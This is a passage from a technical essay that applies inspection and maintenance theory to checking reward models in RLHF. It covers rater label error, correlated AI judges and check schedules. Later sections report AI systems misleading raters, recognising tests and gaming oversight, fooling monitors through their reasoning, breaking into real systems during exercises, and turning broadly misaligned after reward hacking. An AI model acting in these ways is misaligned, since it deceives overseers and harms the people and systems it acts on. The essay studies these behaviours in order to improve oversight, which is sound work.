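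Neither reward model should be used to score the trial, because each will give higher scores to the policy trained against it. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) gives an example from marketing, where a language model refined promotional messages over several rounds. Between the first and second rounds, the total gain rose slightly from 0.317 to 0.330 when measured by an in-sample reward model, but fell from 0.355 to 0.221 when measured by one trained on held-out data. A held-out reward model is therefore a useful extra check, but it may share errors with the others if its labels came from the same raters.

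Reviewers should also read the trial policies' highest-scoring responses. Counting known flaws isn't enough, because Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model led mostly to new flaws. The reviewers should know what to look for, including sycophancy, and have the authority to delay a release. If the new policy doesn't win the comparison, the lab should find out why before using the new reward model, even though it has already paid for the refresh.

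If the new reward model passes, the lab trains the real policy against it and releases that policy in stages. Meta typically ran a new version on 10% of its traffic for a week and compared it with the current version on another 10%. Seven of the eight versions it tested this way after launch increased engagement. But engagement and approval can rise because a chatbot flatters people, and a week is too short to show whether they regret it later. A staged release should also track complaints and scores on separate tests of behaviour. OpenAI plans to add an early stage in which volunteers report problems directly.

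The lab should keep the previous policy ready to serve until the new one has been in general use for some time. It should also keep the old reward model, its settings and its training comparisons, so engineers can go back to the old rewards if they roll back the policy.

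## Adjusting the plan when labels become less reliable

The running example assumes that raters pick the wrong response a constant 10% of the time. But that rate can double while a lab keeps paying the same vendor $20 per comparison. Checks, refreshes and acceptance tests all rely on these labels, so the lab has to adjust all of them when the labels get worse.

### Why the same money buys worse labels

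As models take on harder tasks, their work becomes harder to judge. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared finished pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of the pairs. If every pair has a right answer and experts err independently, 71% agreement implies that almost 18% of labels are wrong.

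Raters agree far more often on narrow questions. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts agreed 99.8% of the time on whether a piece of work met objective criteria, such as a computed value being within a given tolerance. But labs increasingly use programs and rubrics for questions like these, which leaves human raters with the comparisons they find hardest to agree on.

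Raters don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If all the reversals were slips, the error rate would be 20% per judgment, but the sample is tiny and some people may have changed their minds. Tiredness probably causes more slips over a long session, though this study didn't measure it.

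Some raters use AI to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. The share may be lower for comparisons, which take less effort than writing. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect AI use without knowing the right answers, by scoring workers on how much information their labels add to what an AI model would have supplied.

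Labs may also show raters AI suggestions on purpose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers, who supplied over 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its score rose by as much as 0.56 in some categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward model's score would rise similarly if the raters whose labels are used to grade it had seen suggestions from a model with the same biases.

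### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Policy training itself may make responses harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 raters had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers trained two policies for the reading task, one with a task-specific reward model and one with a general chatbot reward model.

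| Task | Raters' error rate, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the policies more accurate, but raters approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote. In the reading task, the trained policy backed wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. When raters are wrong more than half the time, as in the first row, their labels are less accurate than random guesses.

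Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found serious problems with the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the reward models were never given the passage. The policy received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy and had it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

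The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The raters in 2024 did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary RLHF raises label error. The danger is probably greatest where a lab's raters and reward models, like those in the faulty setup, judge responses without the material they need to check them.

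### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges don't get tired, and on average they can come close to human experts. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared two AI judges with two experts on emotional-support replies, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges' agreement with the experts' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. The experts agreed with each other at 0.80 on how soothing a reply was, but at 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view.

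Taking a vote among several judges helps less than it might seem because, like reward models, they often share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure how much information a group of judges provides. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. They tested five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, on 1,133 comparisons. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even greater loss for its panel of nine, and found that the best single judge did better than the panel.

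Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, but more of their mistakes are the same. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on a general benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, their average accuracy was only 71%, with a correlation of 0.60. Hossain and colleagues also tested a majority vote of these three and three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models, which made different mistakes, raised the vote's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety set and from 90.0% to 91.5% on the general benchmark. But the original three alone did better on the general benchmark, at 93.3%.

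Judges can share the policy's mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and, in some cases, models from the same provider. They underrated stronger models because they couldn't recognise right answers to questions that they, the judges, got wrong. If a lab keeps the same judge while the policy improves, the judge will increasingly mark down correct responses.

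Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models' errors were about as correlated across providers as among three models from Google. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but didn't remove the shared blind spot. It also describes a test that needs no labels. The researchers give two judges a pair of claims that can't both be true, and if both judges accept both claims, they must share an error.

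### What label errors do to checks

If raters' errors are unrelated to the reward model's, the match rate given earlier can be written as

$$e + a(1-2e)$$

with true agreement $a$ and label error rate $e$. Label errors therefore shrink any difference in agreement by a factor of $1-2e$. In the running example, the four-point gap between a new reward model and a failed one becomes 3.2 points at 10% error, 2.4 at 20% and 1.6 at 30%. At 50%, it disappears. The number of comparisons needed to detect the gap grows roughly with the square of the shrinkage.

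The next table uses the earlier formulas for check size and interval, with the same 10% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a failure.

| Label error rate | Comparisons per check | Cost of a check | Cheapest interval | Weekly cost of checks if undetected failure may last 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | $18,000 | 4.4 weeks | $34,000 |
| 20% | 1,760 | $35,200 | 6.1 weeks | $66,000 |
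| 30% | 4,200 | $84,000 | 9.5 weeks | $158,000 |

Under the cost-minimising rule, the lab checks less often as labels get worse. This is sound if the price of a check is the only thing that has changed. The lab spends more on checks, about $8,900 a week instead of $4,100, but each check costs so much more that the lab runs fewer of them. At 30% label error, the reward model would be failing undetected about 18% of the time, compared with 8% at 10% error.

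However, harder tasks and more persuasive responses probably also make reward models fail more often and do more damage when they fail. If the failure rate doubles while label error rises from 10% to 20%, the best interval is 4.3 weeks, almost the same as before. Before a lab lengthens its interval because labels have become worse, it should check whether its estimates of the failure rate and weekly loss are still right.

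If the lab keeps a fixed limit on undetected failure, the interval between checks stays at about half a week and only spending rises. At 30% label error, the lab would need almost 7,900 comparisons a week to stay within that limit, which few labs would pay for. If it keeps buying 900 comparisons per check instead, each check will find only 60% of failures at 20% error and 38% at 30%, even if the lab knows the new error rate and adjusts the alarm threshold.

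A rise in label error is worse if the lab doesn't notice it. Suppose label error rises from 10% to 20% and the lab still raises an alarm at 634 matches or fewer out of 900. A reward model that hasn't degraded will now match the raters on only 66.8% of pairs, so nearly every check will raise an alarm, and the lab will blame the reward model for the raters' errors. Even a rise to 12% triples the false-alarm rate, from 10% to 30%.

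Errors that the raters and the reward model share have the opposite effect. If their errors are unrelated and 10% of labels are wrong, raters and a failed reward model are both wrong on 2.6% of pairs. If that share rises to 4.2% while the overall error rates stay the same, the failed model will match the raters on 72.4% of pairs, the rate expected of a new model. The lab can't detect this failure by buying more comparisons from the same raters.

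### When a refresh does harm

Random label errors mostly make a refresh poor value for money. A refresh can buy 20,000 comparisons. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, each comparison contains roughly $(1-2e)^2$ times as much information as a perfect label, so the 20,000 are worth about 12,800 perfect labels at 10% error and 3,200 at 30%. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, a quarter as many comparisons lowers the best achievable gain by only about 8%. A refresh with noisier labels can still leave the reward model worse than before, but the acceptance test has a fair chance of detecting this.

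Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the old reward model is at 75% agreement, and new labels correct its mistakes on 3% of pairs. But the policy has learned to write persuasive wrong answers, and on another 5% of pairs the new raters prefer these to correct answers. The old model ranked those pairs correctly because earlier raters had not been fooled. After the $400,000 refresh, true agreement is 73%, which is below the failure threshold.

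If the raters whose labels trained the new reward model also run its acceptance test, the model will pass. The old and new models disagree on 8% of pairs, and apart from random slips, these raters side with the new one on all of them. They will probably prefer the new trial policy too, since it will produce more of the answers that persuade them. The people who judge a new reward model should therefore be more reliable than those whose labels trained it, or at least have different weaknesses.

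Before refreshing the reward model, a lab should have its current raters judge some old pairs whose correct labels experts have already settled. If the raters make more mistakes than earlier raters did on those pairs, the check that suggested a refresh may have raised a false alarm, and new labels could be worse than the existing ones.

### When to spend on raters first

For random errors, a lab can compare the price of better labels with the price of more labels. Replacing raters who have an error rate of $e_{\text{old}}$ is worthwhile if

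$$\frac{\text{new price}}{\text{old price}} < \left(\frac{1-2e_{\text{new}}}{1-2e_{\text{old}}}\right)^2$$

If new raters cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, the lab can justify paying them up to about 1.8 times as much per comparison, or $36 instead of $20. If they cut it from 30% to 10%, it can justify paying four times as much, or $80. Using the exact check sizes in the table raises these limits to $39 and $93. If the new raters cost less than the relevant limit, the lab should hire them before buying more of the old labels.

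Paying three raters to vote on every pair doesn't meet this test. If each rater is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, but each pair costs three times as much to label. A lab can measure agreement better by spending the same money on single judgements of three different pairs.

Giving raters more practice can be a better use of resources. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked facts in responses from Google's Gemini models. Individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice. If raters improved that much at comparisons, the check in the running example would need about 1,450 comparisons instead of 2,600.

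The price test doesn't apply to systematic errors, because more labels only make the reward model more confident in the same mistake. If the policy now writes a kind of response that consistently misleads raters, a lab should give them more time, better source material or expert help, or replace them, before it refreshes the reward model.

### Comparing the remedies

The cheapest way to find out how often raters err is to give them items with known answers, such as pairs in which a program or reference document confirms that one response contains an error. A lab can mix these items into ordinary work without marking them. With the same chances of a false alarm and a miss as in the running example, detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% takes about 50 judgements, which cost $1,000 at $20 each. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 190 judgements.

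The items should include wrong answers from both the starting model and the current policy, as in Wen and colleagues' study. If raters accept the current policy's errors more often than the starting model's, its responses have become more misleading. About 65 wrong answers from each would be enough to detect an increase as large as the one that study found on programming. The main weakness is that known answers exist mostly for factual and technical questions, so good results don't prove that raters can judge the quality of counselling.

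For subjective work, a lab can have a panel of experts judge a small set of pairs and use their verdicts to test ordinary raters and AI judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for AI judges, and used 100 labelled examples to choose between simple majority voting and more complicated rules. The method selected majority voting on each of eight datasets of factual claims, so such a set is probably most useful for measuring errors. The set also needs new pairs as the policy changes.

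However, experts may not agree on a verdict. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses on eight scales after 90 minutes of training together. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Disagreement was especially high on responses about suicide and self-harm.

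The psychiatrists had different standards. One gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI. When another psychiatrist gave a response 4 out of 5 on this scale, the first gave it 2 in 96% of cases. Asking them to compare responses would remove some of this disagreement, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still put two responses in the same order. But one psychiatrist looked first for possible harm, while another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. Averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds, so the lab has to choose a standard before it can use the panel's judgments.

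AI assistance can make raters more accurate, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Showing raters only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the verdict was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest form of help made raters less accurate. A lab therefore has to keep comparing raters who use its assistant with raters who don't.

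Mixing human and AI labels works if the AI's confidence shows when a person would do better. Jain and colleagues' AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human labels for those sentences and AI labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters saw search results and quotations.

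The gain almost vanished on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and crowd workers on questions about science, long documents and deception, among others. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the best human-AI mixture 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to confirm. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones, no better than chance on the deception tasks. On those tasks, people were better at spotting social manipulation and the AI was better at spotting technical threats, so assigning work by type of problem may be more effective than assigning it by the AI's confidence.

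A lab that can use only one of these remedies should check labels against known answers. This doesn't improve the labels, but without it the lab can't tell whether the other three remedies are working. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown, so an outsider judging a lab's labels should ask for that balance and the error rate of each source.

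## Where misalignment risk differs from equipment wear

Misalignment is a different kind of harm from the wear assumed in the maintenance calculations. Comparing a reward model to a machine that wears out works for much of its decline. If a policy starts padding its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher, the lab loses some quality, but it can roughly estimate the loss and recover most of it with a refresh. A misaligned policy pursues something its developers didn't intend, such as a high score by any available means, and it can do serious damage in situations that the raters' comparisons never covered.

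*Inspection Policies in Aircraft Service* (Nechval, Nechval and Vasermanis, 2004) lists the assumptions behind the basic inspection model. A unit either works or has failed, and only an inspection can show which. Inspections are always correct, take no time and don't change the unit. Each inspection and each week of undetected failure has a fixed cost, and the planner knows how likely the unit is to fail at any age.

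Maintenance engineers long ago stopped assuming that tests catch every failure and that lifetimes are known. Nechval and colleagues measure wear in flight hours, much as a lab can measure a reward model's decline in training steps. *A review on condition-based maintenance optimization models for stochastically deteriorating system* (Alaswad and Xiang, 2017) also covers systems with many units and how fully a repair restores a unit. The comparison with equipment therefore allows for reward models that fail silently or wear out with use. The difficulties come from other assumptions, which are reasonable for pumps and bridges but may be badly wrong for a trained policy.

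### Training selects for what the reward model misses

Unlike a pump, a policy can deteriorate fastest in the places that inspection misses, because training acts on the reward model's scores. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses invent a source, which the reward model penalises, and another 5% overstate their confidence, which it rewards. Training makes invented sources rarer and overconfidence more common. After enough training, most of the remaining faults are ones the reward model can't detect. If the raters who run the check also like confident answers, they will miss the same faults.

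*Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) describes a taxpayer who would resume paying just before an inspection if he knew the date. A fixed schedule would not catch him, so the inspector has to choose dates at random. Random checks cost more because a failure goes undetected for a full gap between checks on average, compared with half a gap under a regular schedule. In the running example, with perfect checks, the best average gap is 3.8 weeks and the total cost is about $9,500 a week, 41% more than with regular checks.

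Randomizing check dates does little against ordinary reward hacking, because a policy that has learned to overstate its confidence does so every week. The check's influence on what the lab trains and keeps matters more. Suppose engineers adjust a failed reward model and rerun the check until it passes. If each adjusted version has a 20% chance of passing, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will pass, even if none is better than the original. A lab can limit this risk by reserving some raters and prompts for the final decision, outside training and everyday development, and by recording every attempt.

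### Blind spots that repeat

The earlier formula for imperfect checks assumes that misses are independent, as Cavalcante and colleagues do for valves. Their test misses a failed valve 10% of the time, so it misses the same valve twice in a row only 1% of the time. But if raters can't recognise a certain kind of bad response in March, they probably won't recognise it in April.

Suppose the running example's check misses 20% of failures because it can't detect them at all, and finds the other 80% every time. The lab refreshes its reward model every 26 weeks, so an invisible failure lasts 13 weeks on average. The expected loss is

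$$0.2 \times 0.025 \times 13 \times \$50{,}000 = \$3{,}250 \text{ a week}$$

The interval between checks doesn't appear in this calculation. The lab loses $3,250 a week whether it checks daily or never.

A maintenance planner can treat visible and invisible failures as two separate hazards. The square-root rule applies only to the visible ones, which occur at a rate of 2% a week, so the best interval is 6.0 weeks, compared with 4.4 when misses were independent. A lab that suspects a blind spot should therefore run its usual check less often and put the money into a different kind of check. If another $18,000 check could detect the invisible failures, running it once in the middle of each 26-week cycle would cost about $700 a week and halve the $3,250 loss. This doesn't count the cost of the earlier refreshes it would trigger.

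The scheduled refresh helps only if its labels don't share the blind spot. If they share it, then after a year there is a 23% chance that an invisible failure has begun, and the expected loss is over $11,000 a week and rising.

Changing what a checker sees can matter more than repeating the check. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. An AI monitor that Anthropic later ran on the transcript flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was happening. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Running the monitor ten more times on the full transcript would probably have helped very little.

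Sometimes a monitor does better with the reasoning, though. In another incident, the monitor flagged an internal research model only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A lab needs monitoring both with and without the reasoning, since each can miss what the other finds.

### Behaviour that changes under test

A standard inspection model assumes that testing a unit reveals how it will perform in use. Cavalcante and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful even for machinery. A flood barrier may rise in a test and still fail in a flood, because the conditions differ. They also point to the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose backup power systems would have passed regular tests but supplied no power when the flood came.

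Language models are also harder to test because they can often recognise a test from its content, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may respond differently as a result. Recent lab reports suggest that evaluation awareness is common and, in some models, increasing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5, which didn't always put either into words. Counting the times a model mentions a test therefore underestimates how often it recognises one.

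OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of a test result. The distinction is useful because a model can reason about how it will be graded without changing its behavior.

A good test result is hard to interpret when the model recognises tests. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but according to the news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour in its results were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given how often the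 model recognised tests. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Suppose a policy would misbehave in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It would then misbehave in only 0.1% of tests, and a lab that ran 1,000 tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the policy recognised every test, the lab would see no misbehaviour however many tests it ran.

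Researchers can partly measure this by suppressing the internal signals that accompany evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of such experiments on an Anthropic model, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than two earlier models did without suppression.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Since the exercise was a simulation, these rates may overstate the danger in ordinary use. In the original incident, however, a configuration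 error had given the model access to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and real systems installed the package.

Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain in its tests.

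Random inspection dates don't help if a model can recognise the inspection. Sampling responses from ordinary traffic removes most of this problem for a check of agreement, but it is much less useful for rare and dangerous behaviour, since a week of ordinary conversations may contain no opportunity for it. To find such behaviour, a lab has to review far more material than raters could read. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

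### A new reward model leaves the old policy in place

In Cavalcante and colleagues' model, a replacement makes the system as good as new, but refreshing a reward model doesn't, because the policy keeps whatever it learned from the old reward model until engineers retrain or restart the policy.

An extended model can account for this if the lab can estimate how much of the damage remains after a refresh. In the running example, an extra refresh was worthwhile with 26 weeks until the next scheduled one if the probability of failure exceeded 0.31. Suppose 40% of the weekly loss comes from habits that the policy keeps after the refresh. The refresh then saves only 60% as much, and the threshold rises to 0.51. An alarm from a single check puts the probability at 0.48, so it no longer justifies a refresh by itself. Restarting the policy as well would remove more of the loss, but the lab would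 have to add the cost of that training.

The habits that remain may also be worse than the flaw the policy exploited. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models trained on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways after learning to cheat. The models reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to subvert oversight, according to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training leads to much broader misbehaviour.

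Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. In one evaluation, the model worked as a trading assistant and could invent a violation by a human colleague to expand its own role.

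*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports less consistent results from experiments on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers could reliably get models to cheat, but the amount of other misbehaviour varied widely. One small model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, yet its average misalignment across all the evaluations was 12.8%. When the researchers described the cheats in the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat but became barely more misaligned.

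Anthropic found a clearer difference in a simulation based on another company's incident, an attack on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit its rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how readily they break out of restricted environments, but it hasn't confirmed this.

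These experiments used coding and similar tasks, and in most of them a program judged the output. They don't establish that a policy which learns to raise its score from a preference reward model through padding or flattery will go on to sabotage anything. The counselling policy that opened most of its replies with "Okay" may simply have been worse at counselling. The risk is probably greater when the policy can recognise that it is cheating, but this too needs testing on preference reward models.

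One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which engineers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating is less likely to lead to other misbehaviour. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level seen in models that never learned to cheat. However, they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models that group tested.

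Jose and Stastny also tried to provide the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view in interviews and debates, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, while theirs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. A policy's stated views on cheating are therefore a poor guide to how further training will affect it.

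More training on good examples can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the insecure code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Training on good and bad examples together hid far more misalignment. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions but to 25% of those in the code-like format.

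Inoculation prompting left similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. The trained model behaved well without the prompt but gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with it. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. The researchers still think such methods may be worth using, because they often remove the misbehaviour from ordinary contexts and make it rarer elsewhere.

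Training the policy further against a refreshed reward model resembles the treatment with good examples, so it may also leave some misbehaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. This strengthens the case for restarting a policy that has learned to exploit rewards. The lab should also test the restarted policy on tasks similar to those where the exploit worked.

### One reward model behind every copy

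Copies of a policy fail together because the same training shaped all of them, whereas maintenance planners often assume that units fail independently. With checks every 4.4 weeks, the running example's reward model has an undetected failure about 8% of the time. If 1,000 independent machines were each broken 8% of the time, about 80 would be broken at any moment, and almost never more than 120. But 1,000 running copies of a policy would be either all affected, about 8% of the time, or all unaffected.

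The average loss is the same whether copies fail together or independently, so failing together doesn't change the best interval if harm simply adds up across copies. But common failure removes the protection of having a spare. Two independent machines are both out of order only 0.6% of the time, compared with 8% for two copies of one policy. Among Anthropic's incidents, for example, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise all attacked the same real target.

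Engineers can account for common causes by dividing failures into shared and separate ones. If a tenth of failures are shared, two machines are both out of order about 1.3% of the time, twice as often as if all failures were independent. For copies of a single policy, nearly all misalignment failures are shared. A second policy works as a backup only if its reward model has different weaknesses, and reward models trained on the same labels often have the same ones.

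One advantage is that a single check covers every copy. A railway has to measure each stretch of track, but a lab pays $18,000 to check its reward model whether the policy serves a thousand people or a hundred million. The weekly loss still grows with the number of users, and if both double, the best interval between checks falls from 4.4 weeks to 3.1. A lab should therefore shorten the interval as its product grows, even if its reward models fail no more often.

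### Losses that nobody can estimate

Suppose a failed reward model has a small chance each week of causing $1 billion in harm, in addition to the running example's $50,000 a week. The table gives the best interval for different values of that chance, assuming checks find 80% of failures.

| Weekly chance of the $1 billion harm during a failure | Expected loss per week of failure | Best interval | Cost of checks per week |
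|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $60,000 | 4.0 weeks | $4,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $150,000 | 2.5 weeks | $7,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.05 million | 1.0 weeks | $18,800 |
| 1 in 100 | $10.05 million | 0.3 weeks | $58,200 |

The advice ranges from monthly checks to one every two days, depending on a number that nobody knows. A risk can be estimated even when the possible loss is large. Cavalcante and colleagues cite estimates that a failure of the Thames Barrier during a major flood would cost tens of billions of pounds, but its operators can use long records of river levels to estimate how often they will need it. Labs have no such records for severe harm from misaligned models.

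The square-root rule tolerates smaller errors, but not errors this large. If a lab checks every 4.0 weeks when the true chance is 1 in 100, its total cost is about $758,000 a week, compared with $116,000 at the best interval. If it checks every 0.3 weeks when the true chance is 1 in 100,000, its total cost is about $59,000 a week instead of $9,000. Both costs are about 6.5 times the minimum, but checking too rarely wastes over $600,000 a week, while checking too often wastes about $50,000.

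A lab that can't choose between these values could check every 1.1 weeks, which keeps its cost below twice the minimum for every value in the range. If it treats each row of the table as equally likely, the best interval is 0.6 weeks, because the last row accounts for almost 90% of the average loss. The schedule then depends mostly on the most alarming guess, even if little evidence supports it.

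Failures that the usual check can't detect matter much more at these stakes. If they make up 20% of all failures and the chance of the large harm is 1 in 100, they cost about $650,000 a week with refreshes every 26 weeks. Checking every two days doesn't reduce that cost. A second kind of check, which saved little in the original example, would now be worth far more than running the usual check more often.

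### Keller's minimax schedule and a fixed risk limit

Maintenance theory includes ways to plan without knowing all the inputs. For example, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) includes a minimax schedule, the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad, for a unit whose chance of failure is unknown.

Viscolani (1991), in *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon*, writes out the cost that Keller uses. Let $x(t)$ be the number of checks made by time $t$ and $n(t)$ the number of checks per week at that time. A failure at time $t$ then costs about

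$$C\,x(t) + \frac{L}{2\,n(t)}$$

The first term is the price of the checks so far, and the second is the average loss before the next check.

To make the worst case as cheap as possible, the planner makes this cost the same whenever the failure comes. If one date were more expensive than the others, moving checks towards it would lower the maximum. Over a period of $H$ weeks, the solution is

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\frac{L}{C}}\,\Big(\sqrt{H} - \sqrt{H-t}\Big)$$

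and the planner schedules a check each time $x(t)$ reaches a whole number. The failure rate appears nowhere in the formula.

With 26 weeks between refreshes, the lab in the running example checks at about weeks 6, 11, 15, 19, 22, 24 and 25. It could skip the eighth check, which falls just before the refresh. Each gap is 0.72 weeks shorter than the previous one because the lab has by then paid for one more $18,000 check, and the shorter gap reduces the expected cost of delay by the same amount. A failure therefore costs about $162,000 whenever it happens, while with checks every 5.4 weeks it could cost $206,000. But if nothing fails, this minimax schedule costs $144,000 for its eight checks, twice as much as the regular schedule's four.

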